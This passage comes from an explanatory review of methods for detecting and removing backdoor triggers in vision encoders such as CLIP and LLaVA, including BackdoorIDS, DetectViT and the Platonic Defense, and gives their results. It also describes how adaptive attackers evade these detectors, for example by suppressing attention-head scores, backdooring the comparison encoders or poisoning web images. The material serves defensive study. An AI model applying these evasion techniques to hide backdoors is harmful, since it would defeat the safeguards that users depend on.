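Suppose *s* is 5. If the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.01 apart on average, the radius is 0.05. Later steps of 0.01 to 0.03 are smaller than the radius, so all the embeddings form one group. If the first five embeddings of a triggered image are only 0.0005 apart, the radius is 0.0025, and a later jump of 0.4 splits the sequence into two groups. Huang and colleagues set *s* to 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA, so the user has to adjust it to the type of model.

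PatchProcessing, an older method, also changes parts of the image. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) found that removing or shuffling patches affects a vision transformer's accuracy on clean images differently from its response to a trigger. Their method changes the image several times and counts how often the predicted label changes, so it needs a classifier, whereas BackdoorIDS needs only embeddings.

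Huang and colleagues compared these methods and DeDe on test sets in which 5% of the images carried a trigger. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Attack | Trigger | BackdoorIDS | DeDe | PatchProcessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | White square | 95.8% / 17.4% | 89.0% / 18.5% | 84.3% / 22.7% |
| DRUPE | White square | 82.8% / 19.2% | 69.9% / 20.9% | 74.7% / 25.1% |
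| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | Optimised patch | 93.1% / 28.4% | 70.2% / 25.3% | 63.1% / 31.8% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | Optimised patch | 95.8% / 25.8% | 55.1% / 28.0% | 83.0% / 26.8% |
| BadVision | Faint optimised pattern | 97.0% / 23.8% | 7.0% / 29.7% | 41.0% / 27.5% |

BackdoorIDS had the highest detection rate in every row of the table. Against BadVision, DeDe flagged clean images more than four times as often as triggered ones. PatchProcessing did much better on CLIP's vision transformer than on its ResNet-50, as expected from the method's design.

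The masking signal therefore works for patches and for at least one faint pattern that covers the whole image. None of these attacks uses a frequency-domain trigger. A pattern like CTRL's also covers the whole image, so it might behave like BadVision's, but this is a guess.

The triggered images that BackdoorIDS misses are less dangerous than those it catches. With DRUPE, the backdoor worked on 89.5% of the caught images and 49.0% of the missed ones. This makes sense, because if a trigger has little effect on the embedding, the embedding doesn't jump when the trigger disappears.

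BackdoorIDS can fail on compressed images. On CLIP's vision transformer, it stopped detecting BadCLIP's triggered images once JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100. It also adds delay, because the encoder has to process nearly 200 versions of each image. On LLaVA, which itself takes 9.9 seconds to answer, screening added 3.2 seconds per image.

### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 17% to 28% is a serious problem when triggered images are rare. If a share *p* of the images carries a trigger, and a method has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *q*, the share of alarms that are real is

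$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)q}$$

The table applies this to a million incoming images. It uses BackdoorIDS's results for BadEncoder, where the false-alarm rate was lowest, and for BadCLIP on ResNet-50, where it was highest.

| | Triggered images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% triggered, BadEncoder | 47,890 of 50,000 | 165,110 | 22% |
| 5% triggered, BadCLIP | 46,540 of 50,000 | 269,610 | 15% |
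| 1 in 10,000 triggered, BadEncoder | 96 of 100 | about 173,800 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 triggered, BadCLIP | 93 of 100 | about 283,800 | 1 in 3,000 |

Even when 5% of images carry a trigger, as in the tests, more than three-quarters of the alarms are false. If only 1 in 10,000 carried one, someone would have to look through about 174,000 flagged images to find 96 triggered ones. Rejecting every flagged image would stop about a hundred triggered images, but it would also turn away between a sixth and more than a quarter of all legitimate ones.

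The user can trade some detection for fewer false alarms. With a coarser grid of 8 by 8 squares, the false-alarm rate for BadCLIP on the vision transformer fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, and the detection rate from 95.8% to 86.4%. If one image in 10,000 carried a trigger, about one alarm in 770 would then be real. Huang and colleagues also report that calculating the radius from more embeddings can bring false alarms close to zero, and that their method still detects more triggered images than the others do.

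### Reading the attention heads

In November 2026, the same group (Huang, Li and colleagues) published *DetectViT*, which describes a method with far fewer false alarms. The method uses the attention weights that a vision transformer already computes. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the image patches. When the image is clean, different heads usually concentrate on different parts of it.

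DetectViT computes two scores. The first is the average cosine similarity between the heads' weights in a layer, and it rises when a patch trigger draws all the heads to one spot. The second measures how unequally the heads concentrate, and it rises when a faint pattern affects some heads more than others. For this, DetectViT calculates the entropy of each head's weights,

$$H_h=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{h,i}\log a_{h,i}$$

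and then the variance of *H*ₕ across the heads. Here *a*ₕ,ᵢ is the weight that head *h* gives to patch *i*. For both scores, DetectViT uses the layer with the highest value.

In an image with four patches, one attention head might have the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). Their similarity is 0.31. If a patch trigger in the last position gives both heads the second set of weights, the similarity rises to 1. If a faint pattern makes one head put all its weight on a single patch and the other spread its weight evenly, their entropies are 0 and 1.39, with a variance of 0.48. The variance is 0 in the first two cases.

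The user uses 64 or 128 presumably clean images from any source to set a threshold for each score. DetectViT flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above that score's average on those images.

| Attack | DetectViT, detection | DetectViT, false alarms | BackdoorIDS, detection | BackdoorIDS, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% | 1.6% | 80.8% | 9.7% |
| TrojViT | 90.8% | 5.9% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
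| BadCLIP | 100% | 0.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| BadVision | 96.0% | 3.0% | 96.0% | 16.0% |

BadViT and TrojViT attack vision transformers with optimised patches. BackdoorIDS misses TrojViT because that backdoor is in the final classification layer and leaves the embeddings normal.

When its thresholds were set with photographs of plants and animals, DetectViT had a false-alarm rate of 0.17% for BadCLIP. If 1 image in 10,000 carried a trigger, about one alarm in 18 would be real. With 128 food photographs, the false-alarm rate was 8.5%, and only about one alarm in 850 would be real. The source of these photographs therefore matters more than the phrase "any source" in the method's description suggests.

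Huang and colleagues tested five additional attacks, including one with a low-frequency trigger, and report an AUC of at least 0.97 for each. The AUC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to keep the scores low. With BadVision, this reduced the detection rate from 96% to 0%, but also the attack success rate from 99% to 35%. An undetected trigger that works about a third of the time could still be useful to an attacker, so Huang and colleagues go too far in concluding that hiding these signs destroys the attack. DetectViT also depends on a special summary token that some vision transformers lack, and it can't screen images for a ResNet, which has no attention heads.

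### Cleaning the image

A user can try to remove any trigger from every image before the encoder processes it, rather than deciding which images carry a trigger and rejecting them. ZIP transforms the image in a way meant to damage the trigger, then restores the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. SampDetox adds noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model.

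In March 2026, Huang and colleagues compared both with BackdoorIDS. They counted a flagged clean image as an error, so false alarms lower BackdoorIDS's clean accuracy. For BadVision, they used a caption score instead of accuracy.

| Defence | BadEncoder, ASR | BadEncoder, clean accuracy | BadCLIP (transformer), ASR | BadCLIP (transformer), clean accuracy | BadVision, ASR | BadVision, caption score |
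|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 79.1% | 100.0% | 61.4% | 99.0% | 85.3 |
| ZIP | 15.9% | 62.2% | 54.7% | 47.5% | 82.0% | 72.3 |
| SampDetox | 11.4% | 63.5% | 46.6% | 49.3% | 44.0% | 67.6 |
| BackdoorIDS | 4.5% | 65.7% | 4.1% | 46.9% | 3.0% | 68.7 |

Both cleaning methods worked fairly well on BadEncoder's white square and much less well on the optimised triggers. BadVision's ASR was still 82% after ZIP and 44% after SampDetox, even though its trigger is a faint pattern that added noise might be expected to wash out. Cleaning also reduced accuracy about as much as BackdoorIDS's false alarms did, because it damages ordinary images too.

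### Disagreement with trusted comparison encoders

Checking for disagreement requires at least one other encoder that the user trusts. A backdoored encoder may treat a dog with a white square as a truck, but an independently trained encoder should still treat it as a dog. The Platonic Defense, published by Chen and colleagues in June 2026, turns this disagreement into a score. The name comes from the hypothesis that large encoders trained separately arrive at similar descriptions of the world. Chen and colleagues support this hypothesis by showing that encoders trained in very different ways largely agree on which images are similar, while untrained networks of the same designs hardly agree.

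The user can't compare the embeddings directly, because each encoder uses its own coordinates and may produce vectors of a different length. The defence therefore trains an additional network to convert them into comparable vectors. If *h*ₛ is the converted vector from the suspect encoder and *h*₁ to *h*_K are those from *K* comparison encoders, the score, called the energy *E*, satisfies

$$-E=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}(h_s,h_k)+\beta$$

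where training also sets the numbers *α* and *β*. A low energy means agreement. In the main experiments, *K* is 2 and the comparison encoders are SigLIP 2 and DINOv2.

The network learns from clean images alone. It is trained to give a low energy when all the embeddings come from the same image and a high energy when they come from different images, such as a truck's embedding from the suspect encoder and a dog's from the others. An image of a dog with a trigger produces much the same combination, so the network doesn't need to see triggers in training.

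With invented values of 10 for *α* and −4 for *β*, a clean image whose similarities are 0.9 and 0.8 (mean 0.85) gets −*E* = 10 × 0.85 − 4 = 4.5. The network's estimated probability of a match is 1/(1 + *e*^*E*), which is 98.9% here. If a trigger lowers the similarities to 0.1 and 0, −*E* is −3.5 and the probability is 2.9%.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal score, the average energy of mismatched embeddings exceeds that of matched ones by at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder and the comparison encoders. Mismatches are therefore easier to detect when the encoders' embeddings share more information. But the proof concerns embeddings from randomly paired images. An attacker chooses the target embedding for triggered images and could pick a class that resembles the original, so the proof does not guarantee that backdoors will be detected.

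The score separated clean images from triggered ones almost perfectly in two tests, with an AUC of 0.9999 for a patch attack on CLIP and 0.9988 for Noisy Alignment.

### Correcting the embedding

The Platonic Defense can also replace a bad embedding with a plausible one, so that the user's classifier still gets an answer. A second version of the network learns to remove noise from embeddings. During training, it gets a clean embedding *z* from the suspect encoder with random noise *ε* added at strength *σ*, together with the comparison encoders' embeddings *c* of the same image. Its output *D* should be the original embedding:

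$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(\sigma)\,\big\lVert D(z+\sigma\varepsilon,\;c,\;\sigma)-z\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The factor *λ*(*σ*) balances the different noise strengths. When a dog image contains the trigger, the suspect encoder produces an embedding typical of a truck, but the comparison encoders produce embeddings typical of a dog. Over 20 steps, the network moves the suspect encoder's embedding towards the one that encoder would normally give a dog image. The result is still in the suspect encoder's coordinates, so the user doesn't have to retrain the classifier.

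Chen and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet encoder with seven attacks that cover all three trigger families: SSL-Backdoor, CorruptEncoder, CTRL, BLTO, Noisy Alignment, BadEncoder and DRUPE. The average ASR fell from 99.18% to 3.43%, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, to 77.47%. Across two attacks on CLIP, the average ASR after correction was 0%, with 54.80% accuracy on triggered images and 64.03% on clean ones.

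Noisy Alignment was the hardest of the seven attacks to defend against, with an ASR of 18.2% after correction. The overall average implies that the other six averaged about 1% and that none exceeded 6%. Training the detection and correction networks together lowered Noisy Alignment's ASR to 4.2%.

The starting ASR of 99.18% is far higher than CTRL and SSL-Backdoor reached on ImageNet-100 in their original papers. Chen and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning a pre-trained encoder on small poisoned datasets and directly optimising the embeddings of triggered images. The test therefore reproduces the attacks' triggers more faithfully than their original poisoning methods. A weaker backdoor that shifts embeddings less might be harder to detect, though it would also do less harm.

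The correction depends on the comparison encoders. Chen and colleagues tried to correct embeddings without them by adjusting each one so that DeDe's decoder could rebuild the image more accurately. In one setting this lowered BadEncoder's ASR from 100% to 22.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 47.4%. Accuracy on triggered images never exceeded 0.2%. DeDe's reconstruction error can show that an embedding doesn't fit the image, but it doesn't contain enough information to recover the correct embedding.

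A user who trusts SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 could often build the classifier on one of them instead of the suspect encoder. The defence makes more sense when the suspect encoder does something the trusted ones can't, for example because its supplier trained it on medical images. The user then needs clean images from that field to train the correction network, and has to run three encoders on every image.

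### When the comparison encoders have backdoors too

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and can make the same trigger work on the comparison encoders. The four encoders in this test were SigLIP 2, DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec. AIMv2 learned by generating images piece by piece, and VLM2Vec takes its embeddings from a multimodal language model.

| Comparison encoders with a backdoor | Accuracy on triggered images | ASR |
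|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| AIMv2 | 59.6% | 0.0% |
| VLM2Vec | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| SigLIP 2 and VLM2Vec | 5.7% | 78.2% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Whether SigLIP 2 is backdoored matters more than how many encoders are. The ASR stayed below 4% when the other three encoders had backdoors and SigLIP 2 was clean, but it was 25.7% when only SigLIP 2 had one. The correction network evidently learned to rely on SigLIP 2 more than on the others, so adding comparison encoders doesn't spread the risk evenly. The main experiments use only two comparison encoders, and SigLIP 2 is one of them.

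An attacker could rarely alter the weights of several encoders from different organisations. Poisoning images on the public web is a more realistic way to reach them all, since the images could enter the training data of both the suspect encoder and the encoders meant to check it, even if each was trained separately.
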